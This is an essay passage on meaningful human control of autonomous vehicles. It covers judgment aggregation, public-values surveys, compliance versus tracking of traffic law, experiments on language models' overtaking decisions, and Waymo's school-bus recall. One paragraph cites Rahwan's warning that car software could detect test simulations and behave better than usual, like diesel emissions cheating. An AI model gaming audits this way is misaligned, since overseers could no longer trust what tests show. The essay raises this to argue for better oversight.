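The majority's views are inconsistent even though each legislator's are consistent. A majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, but a majority rejects R, although everyone agrees that R is true if and only if P and Q both are. If a taxi were programmed to accept whatever the majority accepts, P and Q would imply that it may cross, but the vote on R in the final column would imply that it may not. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the legislators already know all there is to know about the van.

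"Follow the majority" is an incomplete instruction until somebody decides which votes count, and having the taxi wait does not avoid that decision. Waiting gives the same result as counting only the votes on R, so the designer who made waiting the default has chosen that method for the legislators.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered this pattern in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Pettit extended it to political assemblies, committees and other groups, and called it the *discursive dilemma*. Mongin (2018) reports in *Judgment Aggregation* that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution. List and Pettit (2004) explain in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They had earlier proved that no procedure for combining judgements can guarantee consistent results while meeting some minimal conditions.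 Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of individual views, count every member equally, and settle each question only by the votes on that question, using the same rule for every question.

The conflict does depend on a particular pattern of disagreement. Some groups of legislators could stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. If such a group has an odd number of members, the one in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's views are the same as hers and just as consistent. Ahmed, Beth and Carl cannot form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

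A fixed procedure removes the contradiction. Under a *premise-based* procedure, the group votes on P and Q and infers R, so the taxi crosses. Under a *conclusion-based* procedure, the group votes only on R, so the taxi waits. The theory of meaningful human control gives some reason to prefer the premise-based procedure, because the theory requires a system to follow reasons and not just verdicts. Beth wants the taxi to wait because she thinks cars may never cross the line for an obstruction, and Carl wants it to wait because he thinks the van isn't an obstruction. A majority rejects each of these reasons, so a taxi that waits is following a verdict for which the group as a whole has no reason.

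But the premise-based procedure sends the taxi over the line when two of the three legislators think it should stay where it is. It also gives legislators a reason to vote insincerely. If Carl foresees the result, he can get his way by voting no on Q, against his real opinion. The record would then suggest that the legislature opposes crossing the line for any obstruction, and cars would follow a reason that most of its members reject.

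Parliaments seldom vote on individual cases like the van. They are more likely to settle a general question like Q, let a regulator define "obstruction", and leave the car to detect one. This resembles a premise-based procedure divided among several bodies. Parliament could also authorise one official to settle all three questions. Mongin notes that with a single judge, the two procedures always give the same result. A board of regulators could face the same dilemma as the legislators unless it also fixed a procedure.

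A procedure yields an answer, but it doesn't show that the society already had a single view. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a political community should act on a coherent set of principles, as one person with integrity would. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) argue that paradoxical cases undermine this ideal. If the legislators choose the premise-based procedure, the taxi follows reasons that the group has adopted through its rules, much as Collins and Tan would say. If they choose the other procedure, the same three people with the same opinions leave the taxi waiting behind the van.

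### Putting the public where the operator was

Legislators and regulators at least have procedures, but much of driving falls outside their rules, and there the substitution claim relies on the public's values. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) made an influential proposal for incorporating those values. He begins with the older idea of a human in the loop, an operator who supervises an automated process. The operator can notice and correct the system's mistakes, and others can hold the operator accountable.

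Rahwan thinks this arrangement suits systems whose purpose nobody disputes, such as an autopilot that has to land a plane safely. But people disagree about what an algorithm that controls millions of cars should aim for. They have to settle how to trade one value against another, and who benefits and who loses out. For instance, a small change to the software might make passengers safer and pedestrians less safe. Rahwan compares the public to citizens under a government, and wants society's values, rather than one operator's judgement, to guide the supervision of such systems.

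Rahwan suggests that researchers could find out what people value through surveys or from what they write on social media. Voting methods could help settle the trade-offs, or designers could follow a proposal by the philosopher Derek Leben, who draws on John Rawls. Leben argues that if people didn't know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian in an unavoidable crash, they would choose to have the car make the worst outcome as mild as possible. Auditors would then test whether cars comply, for example by simulating traffic to see whether a car shifts risk onto cyclists. Rahwan warns that the software might detect the simulation and behave better than usual, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests, so auditors would also have to monitor cars on real roads.

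Rahwan summarizes society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. His proposal adds the public but keeps the operator, whom the substitution claim removes. He also concedes that society-in-the-loop works on a different time scale, more like public feedback on legislation than feedback on frequent small decisions. If people learn in June that taxis pass too close to cyclists, they can press the regulator to require a wider gap by autumn, but they cannot stop a taxi as it passes a cyclist. The public can therefore take over the operator's choices between values, but not the job of catching mistakes as they happen.

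### What forty million choices can show

The best-known attempt to measure the public's values for driverless cars is the Moral Machine, a website that Rahwan and his colleagues launched in 2016. Visitors choose whether a car that cannot avoid an accident should stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills at least one person or animal. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

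Visitors answered in sessions of thirteen dilemmas. The website varied nine factors at once, including how many would die, whether they were old or young, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the average effect of each factor. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since one side always survived, people spared the young about three times in four.

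Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. Spain fell into the Western cluster and France into the Southern one, so a car that followed each cluster's averages might have to change its priorities at the border between the two countries.

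There are good grounds for not treating these results as a society's reasons. The visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. The website also told visitors exactly who would die, whereas a real car can only estimate this. Awad and colleagues also expect that preferences may change once driverless cars have killed real people.

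More fundamentally, a preference in a dilemma may not be a considered value. Visitors clicked on an outcome without having to explain it, hear objections or live with the result as a rule for everyone. They showed, for instance, a weaker but clear tendency to spare executives over homeless people, and many who chose that way might be ashamed to defend it as a policy. If a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons, a choice's popularity doesn't by itself show that there is a good reason for it.

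Like the votes on R, the clicks are verdicts. Awad and colleagues inferred from them which factors influenced people, but two visitors could spare the same child for incompatible reasons. The visitors also had no way to reach a joint judgement, so they were more like the crowd of pedestrians than a court. Their average answer accurately describes many individuals, but it isn't the view of any group.

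The survey can still help a regulator foresee resistance to a policy, and Awad and colleagues hope it will prompt governments to organise inclusive public consultations. In a consultation, people could hear the other side and revise their opinions, which would bring the result closer to a considered value. The subject of the consultation would also matter, because a taxi seldom has to choose whom to kill but constantly has to decide how much room to leave a cyclist. The 2025 guidelines for ethically ambiguous everyday driving are closer to what a taxi needs than a survey about failed brakes.

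### When the law and the public disagree

In 2017, a German ethics commission published rules for automated driving. One gives human life priority over animal life, which agrees closely with the survey. Another prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the survey's strongest results. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public's preferences. But they expect officials who refuse children a special status to struggle to explain why, and to face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

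Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of reasons doesn't settle whether law or public values should prevail when they conflict, since both are at its distal end. Taken literally, their exclusion rule might even favour public values, because a value such as protecting the young is more general than a statute about crossings. A car could then ignore a statute whenever it conflicted with a popular value, though they don't draw this conclusion.

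The practical case for putting the law first is strong where the law clearly covers the situation. Anyone can look up a statute, and voters can press their representatives to change it. Public values have no official text, so somebody has to decide what they are. For a driverless taxi, that would probably be the manufacturer, which has no democratic mandate. People in different countries also differ in how much weight they give the law. Moral Machine users from countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

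Putting the law first means that cars will follow an outdated or unjust statute until somebody changes it, but it still leaves the public a large role. Rahwan discusses the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought that people know too little about most policies to do more than check the government's use of its power. Rahwan agrees that people cannot master every technical question, but replies that experts cannot dictate what a society should value. Under this division of labour, public values guide the choice between lawful options and provide reasons to change the law.

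Unelected regulators will write many of the detailed rules, and it is fair to question whether they speak for the public. The German commission did not speak for the public on age, if that means sharing its opinions. But a regulator who simply copied public opinion would have to let cars favour executives over homeless people.

Regulators more plausibly speak for the public when they act on authority that the public has given them and can take back. In Doerfler's example, a company's lawyer can settle a lawsuit on its behalf because its members have left such decisions to her. A parliament delegates in much the same way when it passes a law letting the road authority define "obstruction", so there is more reason to treat the authority's definition as society's than a guess at what the legislators secretly intended.

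The delegation covers only what parliament handed over. Jorgensen and Shepsle point out that legislators who cannot agree sometimes leave gaps in the law on purpose. If a regulator fills such a gap without being instructed to, the policy is its own. A taxi that follows the policy is still tracking a regulator's reasons, which premise 1 counts as relevant, but they can hardly be called the public's reasons. Suppose the road authority requires taxis to leave cyclists a metre of room and most people want a metre and a half. The authority can claim to speak for the public only if people can find out what it decided, make it explain why, and get parliament to overrule it.

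## Following the law compared with merely complying with it

Suppose parliament has let the road authority decide how much room taxis must leave cyclists, and the authority has chosen one metre. The taxis must still follow that rule, and Premise 2 of the argument for substitution holds that a machine without an operator can. A clean driving record would not prove this, because a car can comply with a rule for years without responding to it.

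### Two cars and a new speed limit

Suppose two driverless cars are in a 50 km/h zone. Engineers wrote the number 50 into the first car's code. The second car looks up the limit in a register that the council keeps current. Both drive at 50, so both comply with the law. When the council lowers the limit to 30, the second car slows down the same day, while the first continues at 50.

Only the second car was following the limit all along. It would have slowed to 30 a year earlier if the council had lowered the limit then, while the first would have driven at 50 whatever the council did. Nobody watching the street before the change could have told them apart, because both drove at 50.

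A third car never goes above 20 km/h because its manufacturer is afraid of lawsuits, so it complies with the law without tracking it. A fourth tracks the law by reading the register, but its speedometer shows 2 km/h too little, so it can exceed the limit.

| Car | Speed when the limit is 50 | Speed when the limit is 30 | Complies with both limits? | Tracks the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit fixed in its code | 50 | 50 | No | No |
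| Reads the register | 50 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Never goes above 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Reads the register, faulty speedometer | 52 | 32 | No | Yes |

Residents who only want slow traffic might well prefer the third car. But the council has no influence over its speed. If the limit fell to 10, the car would still do 20. The fourth car breaks the law slightly all day, but the council can slow it by lowering the limit.

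The second car responds directly to the register, and to the council only as long as somebody keeps the register accurate. If a clerk types 80 instead of 30, the car will speed. The first car may respond to the council too. If its manufacturer reads the council's notices and sends out new code within a week, the car and the company together track the limit with a delay of up to a week. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask only that the whole arrangement respond to reasons, so on their view a fixed number in the code doesn't rule out human control. The length of the delay matters, and so does whether anyone at the company is watching for changes.

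### Three tests

Since good conduct alone does not show what a car is responding to, a tester has to change something and see what the car does. Three changes are especially informative:

- *The rule test* changes the rule and keeps the facts the same. When the council lowers the limit, the car should slow down.
- *The facts test* keeps the rule and changes the facts that it depends on. If a limit of 30 applies only during school hours, the car should slow down at eight in the morning but not at midnight.
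- *The exception test* keeps the general rule and adds a circumstance that overrides it. A red light means stop, but the car should go if a police officer waves it through.

Engineers can run all three in a simulator by editing the register or adding a police officer, without waiting for the council to meet. They should also make changes that ought to have no effect. For example, changing the colour of a pedestrian's coat should not affect whether a car gives way.

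The exception test needs care because many exceptions permit an action without requiring it. A car that ignores the officer's signal disobeys the law, but one that never uses a permission to overtake breaks no law, even though it fails to respond to whatever reason the lawmakers had for granting the permission.

A car can pass a test for one rule and fail the same test for another. It can look up speed limits in a register because each limit is a number attached to a stretch of road, but most traffic law does not take this form.

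### Why traffic law is hard to turn into code

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958. A rule forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area where people can argue about whether they apply. In *The Concept of Law*, he called this *open texture*. More careful drafting reduces it but cannot remove it, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts.

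The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with a different case. Townspeople want to put a Second World War military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule forbids it. Fuller concluded that people have to consider what a rule is for even when its words seem clear. His example is more troubling for a programmer because a better definition of "vehicle" would not help.

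In *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017), Henry Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examined Dutch traffic law with driverless cars in mind. He considered the features that have long made law difficult to model on a computer, including vague and open-textured terms, exceptions, conflicts between rules, rule changes, and the need for common sense.

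Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act is vague. It forbids road users to behave in a way that causes or could cause danger, or that hinders or could hinder other traffic, without listing the manoeuvres that count. An engineer could translate part of it into a number, say a gap of two seconds to the vehicle in front. But two seconds may be too short on ice, so the car would fail the facts test where the original wording would not. The car would be following the engineer's interpretation of the law.

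Exceptions are hard because they have exceptions of their own. A car must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves it through, but that exception doesn't apply if the "officer" is a man in fancy dress. Computer scientists have developed *nonmonotonic* logics for this kind of reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a previously justified conclusion. Prakken assessed how useful such logics might be for driverless cars. They can represent an exception that somebody has thought of, but the car must still recognise when it applies, for example by telling a real officer from a man in costume.

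Rules conflict because they protect different things. One traffic rule forbids crossing a solid line, another forbids obstructing traffic, and a third requires drivers to leave room for cyclists. Lawyers have maxims for these cases, such as that a specific rule prevails over a general one, but they leave many conflicts unsettled. An autonomous car needs some way to settle the rest before it has to act.

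### Ranking the rules

Andrea Censi and colleagues, who were building driverless cars at the company nuTonomy, proposed one in 2019 and called it a *rulebook*. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives every possible outcome x a score r(x), which is zero if x respects the rule and grows with the seriousness of the violation. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

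- for every rule r on which y does better, so that r(y) < r(x), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ on which x does better, so that r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome can make up for doing worse on one rule only by doing better on a more important one. If the designers rank all the rules in a single order, the car compares outcomes on the most important rule first and moves on to the next only to break a tie.

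In an invented example, a driverless taxi is behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h on a road with a solid centre line and an empty opposite lane. The taxi can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. The law requires 1.5 metres of clearance. The rulebook's three rules are, in order of priority, clearance, line and progress.

| Option | Clearance (metres short of 1.5) | Line (crossings) | Progress (seconds lost) |
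|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past. Waiting and crossing the line do equally well on clearance, so the taxi compares them on the line rule. Waiting does better on that rule, so the taxi waits and loses forty seconds.

Suppose a new legal exemption lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling below 16 km/h, if the opposite lane is clear. Crossing now scores 0 on the line rule. It ties with waiting on both higher-ranked rules and scores better on the progress rule, at 2 seconds against 40, so the taxi crosses instead of waiting. If the cyclist speeds up to 20 km/h, the exemption no longer applies and the taxi waits again. With this ranking, the taxi passes the exception test and the facts test, and it would pass the rule test too if parliament repealed the exemption.

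If the taxi ranked making progress above not crossing the line, it would cross both before and after the exemption took effect. The exemption would make this conduct lawful but would not change it.

The exemption has a real counterpart. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts on automated vehicles for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. One expert, a British safety consultant, said that drivers in the United Kingdom may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (about 16 km/h).

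Rulebooks make priorities explicit, so a regulator can inspect them, but they can also give absurd results. If the road narrows slightly and crossing would leave only 1.49 metres, the ranking would keep the taxi behind the cyclist, even for an hour, to avoid a shortfall of one centimetre. Designers can tell the taxi to ignore small shortfalls, such as those under five centimetres, but then the designers have chosen the tolerance. The exemption also depends on the taxi's estimate of the cyclist's speed. If the cyclist accelerates from 15 to 17 km/h while the taxi is alongside, the manoeuvre becomes unlawful halfway through.

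The statutes on clearance and solid lines usually don't specify which takes priority, so a designer who puts clearance first is making a choice the law leaves open, even if it is a sensible one.

### What the law leaves open

Before the exemption, the taxi, like any other car, could comply with the law only by waiting. Afterwards, it could lawfully either wait or cross the line, and it crossed because its designers had told it to save time.

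A car complies with the law if its action is lawful. Compliance determines what the car does when only one action is lawful, but if several are, something other than the law must select one. There may also be no lawful action, for instance if a fallen tree blocks the lane where the law forbids both stopping and crossing the line. Then even a law-abiding designer has to decide which rule the car should break.

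L(s) is usually large, as it was for the taxi on a clear road, so a car can track the law perfectly while its designers' preferences determine nearly everything it does. Under the substitution claim, the public's values are supposed to narrow the choice further. Researchers at Delft have tried to find out what that might mean in practice.

### What experts would have the car do

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 of the 35 experts they contacted. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in fields such as motion planning, ethics, human factors and law. The interviewers first asked what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reason, including regulatory compliance, safety, efficiency, comfort, fairness and adaptation to local norms.

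The experts then watched a video in which an automated car, carrying a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. When asked what would happen next and why, some experts predicted what the car would do, and some also said what it should do.

Only one expert said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was also the only one with a background in the law on automated vehicles. Several others thought the car should overtake, although some acknowledged that this would break the rules. They worried about frustrated drivers behind the car, a cyclist feeling pressured by a vehicle that would not pass, and extra emissions. Experts used safety to argue for both options, since staying behind the cyclist avoids a risky manoeuvre but a long queue behind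 a bicycle creates other risks.

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. The car should always put safety first. It should act pragmatically when strict obedience to the law would interfere with legitimate values such as comfort or efficiency, provided safety does not suffer. It should follow the law by default, with limited departures when a more important value requires them.

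The guidelines resemble the ranking under which the taxi in the invented example crossed with or without an exemption. They are also hard to reconcile with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's exclusion rule, under which a traffic law overrides a passenger's wish to be on time because the law is more distal. The experts can avoid this conflict by appealing to an even more general public value, such as everyone's safety, but an appeal to efficiency or comfort would need further argument.

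The experts' answers don't support a simple rule for when a car may break the law. One expert thought cars should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the posted limit, where obeying the limit would increase the risk, but should keep to the law at roundabouts where local drivers routinely ignore it. Another appears both among those who favoured overtaking and as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle.

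The interviews are weak evidence of what the public values. The interviewers recruited experts through their own professional networks and by referral, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They asked for predictions about the video, so the experts who said what the car should do were volunteering an opinion. At least five experts also expected a human driver to take the wheel and overtake. Nobody can do that in a driverless taxi, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the car may break the law or the passenger must be late.

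### Testing whether stated reasons make a difference

A follow-up experiment, *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), used the same road scene to test vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. The models were GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, none of them the newest available. Each model received an image of the road and figures such as the cyclist's speed, 13 km/h, and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Because such models can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran every condition 30 times.

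In the basic scene, the opposite lane was empty and the car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds. The researchers compared instructions that only described the model's job with instructions that also listed the experts' thirteen categories of reason. They put avoiding physical harm first on the list and told the model to weigh the other categories against each other. In some conditions, they also told the model to reason step by step, or to compare the benefits and risks of each option in separate branches. The table shows in how many of 30 runs each model chose to overtake.

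| Model | No stated reasons | Stated reasons | Stated reasons, step by step | Stated reasons, separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 15 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Without the list, no model ever overtook, whichever style of reasoning the researchers asked for. Suryana and colleagues describe this as defaulting to strict rule compliance. The models did comply, but the experiment does not show that they were tracking the rule. A model that always stays behind cyclists would give the same results, like the car that never goes above 20. To find out whether the solid line was stopping the models, the researchers would have had to replace it with a broken one and see whether they then overtook.

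The list of reasons made a large difference to the two bigger models. For the rest of the experiment, the researchers used only GPT-4.1 with separate branches and added an oncoming car. They varied five things: how soon the cars would collide, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had followed the cyclist, and whether the model had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. This gave 120 combinations and 3,600 runs.

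They then fitted a statistical model to the results. With a collision 1.7 seconds away, nobody behind, no hurry, the shortest wait and no limit on the explanation, the predicted chance of overtaking was 12.4 per cent, although in the actual runs at that distance it was close to zero. Changing one thing at a time gave these predictions:

| Change | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
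| Collision 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| A vehicle waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the oncoming car as it should in a facts test, since a bigger gap makes overtaking safer. The passenger being late is a reason to overtake, though a weak one, so it is odd that mentioning it made the model more cautious. The extra time behind the cyclist had no statistically significant effect.

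The last row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to show tracking. The length of an explanation has no bearing on whether a manoeuvre is safe or lawful. Yet in an earlier round, with the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it had no length limit and in none when it had to be brief. Brevity may matter because it leaves the model less room to work through the reasons, but a passenger could hardly guess that her taxi's driving depended on the length of its explanation.

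The effect of a vehicle behind also varied. It made overtaking more likely when there was an oncoming car but less likely when the opposite lane was empty. With separate branches and unlimited explanations, the overtaking rate in the empty-lane case fell from 77 to 40 per cent.

The abstract of *CARE-Drive* presents the method as a test of whether reasons causally influence decisions, but in the discussion the researchers say they make no causal claim. The results probably support a limited one. Adding the list of thirteen reasons changed the models' answers, since the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But the results don't show how the models used the list or, because all the reasons were added together, which ones mattered.

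The standard of success also has problems. The researchers chose their preferred prompt partly because its answers agreed most often with the experts who favoured overtaking. They then counted overtaking as agreement with the experts when a car was approaching, although the experts had seen an empty lane. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the models had to be brief in the first round, which matters a good deal because brevity affected the later results.

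Crossing the line was illegal in every *CARE-Drive* scene, and the models had to acknowledge that it was. Adding the British exemption would be an easy next step, because a cyclist at 13 km/h is slow enough to qualify.

Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, takes up the same problem from the engineering side. Suryana translates people's reasons into a form that software can use and adds a supervisory layer that evaluates a car's possible paths against those reasons. The layer works alongside the existing planning and control software, so manufacturers would not have to replace it.

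The dissertation also describes a driving simulator experiment that compared two ways of sharing control: the driver and the automation either steered together or took turns. Drivers who steered against the automation tended to say that the car understood them less well, so the steering data partly reflected tracking. But the main analysis found no measure of behaviour that was significantly related to how responsible drivers felt. Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking but cannot by themselves establish tracing. Most participants were students or academics, and all of them were in the driver's position. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a driverless taxi, where tracking would be measured against a legislature's reasons. One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation predicts that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under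 meaningful human control".

### Agents that read the law for themselves

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a broader proposal in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and they want companies to design these agents to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for ask them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that today's language models can already read and reason about statutes in ordinary language. This might help with open texture, since a model could consider the purpose of a rule about vehicles in a park. The *CARE-Drive* results are a reason for caution, because a model that can discuss a rule fluently may still act on something irrelevant. The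 proposal also gives the law a smaller role than the substitution claim does, because a law-following agent still works for somebody who tells it what to do within the law.

### Waymo and the school buses

School buses are a hard case because the law about them is so clear. Texas, for example, requires drivers approaching a school bus with its stop signals on to stop and remain stopped. The rule leaves one lawful option and very little room for interpretation, so if driverless cars fail to track it, the failure can't be blamed on vague law.

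On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted that the car had no safety operator on board. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. It opened an investigation on 17 October.

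The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by the time it wrote to Waymo in November. Five of them happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes one incident in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

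| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the earliest software that the later recall covers |
| 22 September | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo releases corrected software |
| 17 November | Waymo completes the update |
| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop operating at school-run times |
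| 5 December | Waymo announces a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 23 January | Federal accident investigators open a separate inquiry |
| November | NHTSA begins to examine whether the recall worked |

According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The cars responded to school buses but not reliably to the signals, which determine what the law requires. A casual observer might miss that they failed the facts test, since a car that slows down and stops at a bus looks law-abiding for the first few seconds.

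In describing the defect, Waymo also mentions features it designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If one of those features made the cars start moving again, the problem was that two sensible rules conflicted and the wrong one took precedence.

The dates show roughly how fast a fleet can respond to a regulator. Waymo had updated its cars 31 days after NHTSA opened its investigation and eight weeks after the incident in Atlanta. The cars didn't have to go to a garage, because a recall can consist of new software. No authority could retrain three thousand human drivers that quickly. But an update can spread a mistake just as fast. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software starting with the release of 20 August, which suggests that an update introduced the defect.

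Waymo responded less readily to the school district. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it thought that the update was sufficient and that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. That may be true, and it would matter a great deal for children's safety. But the claim is about how often the cars comply, and a fleet could illegally pass fewer buses than human drivers do while responding to something other than the law.

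The school district's count kept rising after the update, reaching 20 by 11 December and, according to Education Week (2026), 23 by late January. The incident of 12 January is the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published a preliminary account of it. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car met a bus that was picking up children at about 7:55 a.m., within the hours that the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

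The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three others drove past the bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

Until it received the answer, the car was doing what the law required. It had stopped and sent a query about the fact on which its legal duty depended. The software seems to have given the answer more weight than whatever had made the car stop. The failure therefore belongs to the whole system of car, company and assistant, which is what must track human reasons on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account. An update that only improved the car's recognition of buses might not have prevented the failure.

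In November 2026, NHTSA opened what it calls a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Chen (2026) notes in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the inquiry concerns whether the 2025 recall was effective. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. This is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, since the district had recorded 19 of its 23 incidents by its November letter. The agency is presumably counting later incidents or incidents elsewhere.

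The regulator therefore got new software into every affected car within about a month, but a year later it was still trying to find out whether the software worked. Waymo says its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it has received no citations since March 2026. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the district reports what they record to the police. Where buses have no cameras, a car could drive past one without anyone issuing a citation.

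## Whether following someone's reasons puts that person in control

Under premise 3 of the argument for substitution, anyone whose reasons a system tracks has some control over it, so a council has some control over taxis that track its speed limit. The premise matters little when a car has a driver, because she controls it in the ordinary way whatever else it follows. Without a driver, the claim that somebody outside the car controls it depends entirely on this premise.

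### The thermometer and the driving instructor

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare a controlled system to a thermometer, which illustrates tracking well but control poorly. Mercury follows the temperature more closely than any car follows a council's reasons, yet the temperature doesn't control the mercury as a driver controls a car, because it has no aims, knows nothing about thermometers, and can't decide to do anything differently.

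If the viewer in the Wimbledon example had watched the final live, his belief would have tracked Federer's win, but nobody would say that Federer controlled his beliefs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can use Nozick's idea without implying such control because they make tracking only one necessary condition of control. Premise 3 treats tracking as more than a necessary condition.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues deliberately chose this abstract relation. Classic engineering theories of control concern the causal link between a controller and a device, such as how precisely a car responds to its steering wheel. They propose to rely mainly on tracking, which is how well a system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons and changes with them. But they call these people the system's "designated" controllers. If somebody has to designate the controllers first, tracking measures how well the system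 serves them, and something else must make them controllers.

A defender of premise 3 could answer that a temperature is not a reason, whereas a council's reasons make sense of what a car does. An invented case suggests that making sense of behaviour is not enough for control. A taxi company secretly records how Ruth, a careful driving instructor, drives to work, and every night it adjusts its fleet to drive as she would. If Ruth comes to believe that cyclists need more room, a thousand taxis leave more room the next day. Her reasons make sense of the fleet's behaviour, but it would be absurd to say that she controls a fleet she has never heard of.

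Suppose Ruth now finds out that the company is copying her driving. If it goes on copying her whatever she does, she can slow the fleet by driving slowly. But the company might filter out any day on which she drives a certain way just to influence the fleet. The fleet would then still follow her sincere views about driving, but she could not use her knowledge to influence it.

| Ruth's position | Does the fleet follow her reasons? | Is she in control? |
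|---|---|---|
| She has never heard of the fleet | Yes | No |
| She knows, but the company filters out her attempts to steer it | Yes | No |
| She knows and could steer it, but doesn't bother | Yes | Yes, though she isn't using her control |
| She knows, and drives slowly to slow it down | Yes | Yes |

Control does not seem to require an actual intention to steer. A driver on an empty motorway may make no corrections for a minute and still be in control, because any correction she made would work. Ruth lacks control in the first two rows because she either does not know that the fleet follows her or cannot change what it does.

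Power without understanding is not enough for control either. At international talks on autonomous weapons, an American delegation pointed out that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflexively pressing a button exercises little, if any, judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

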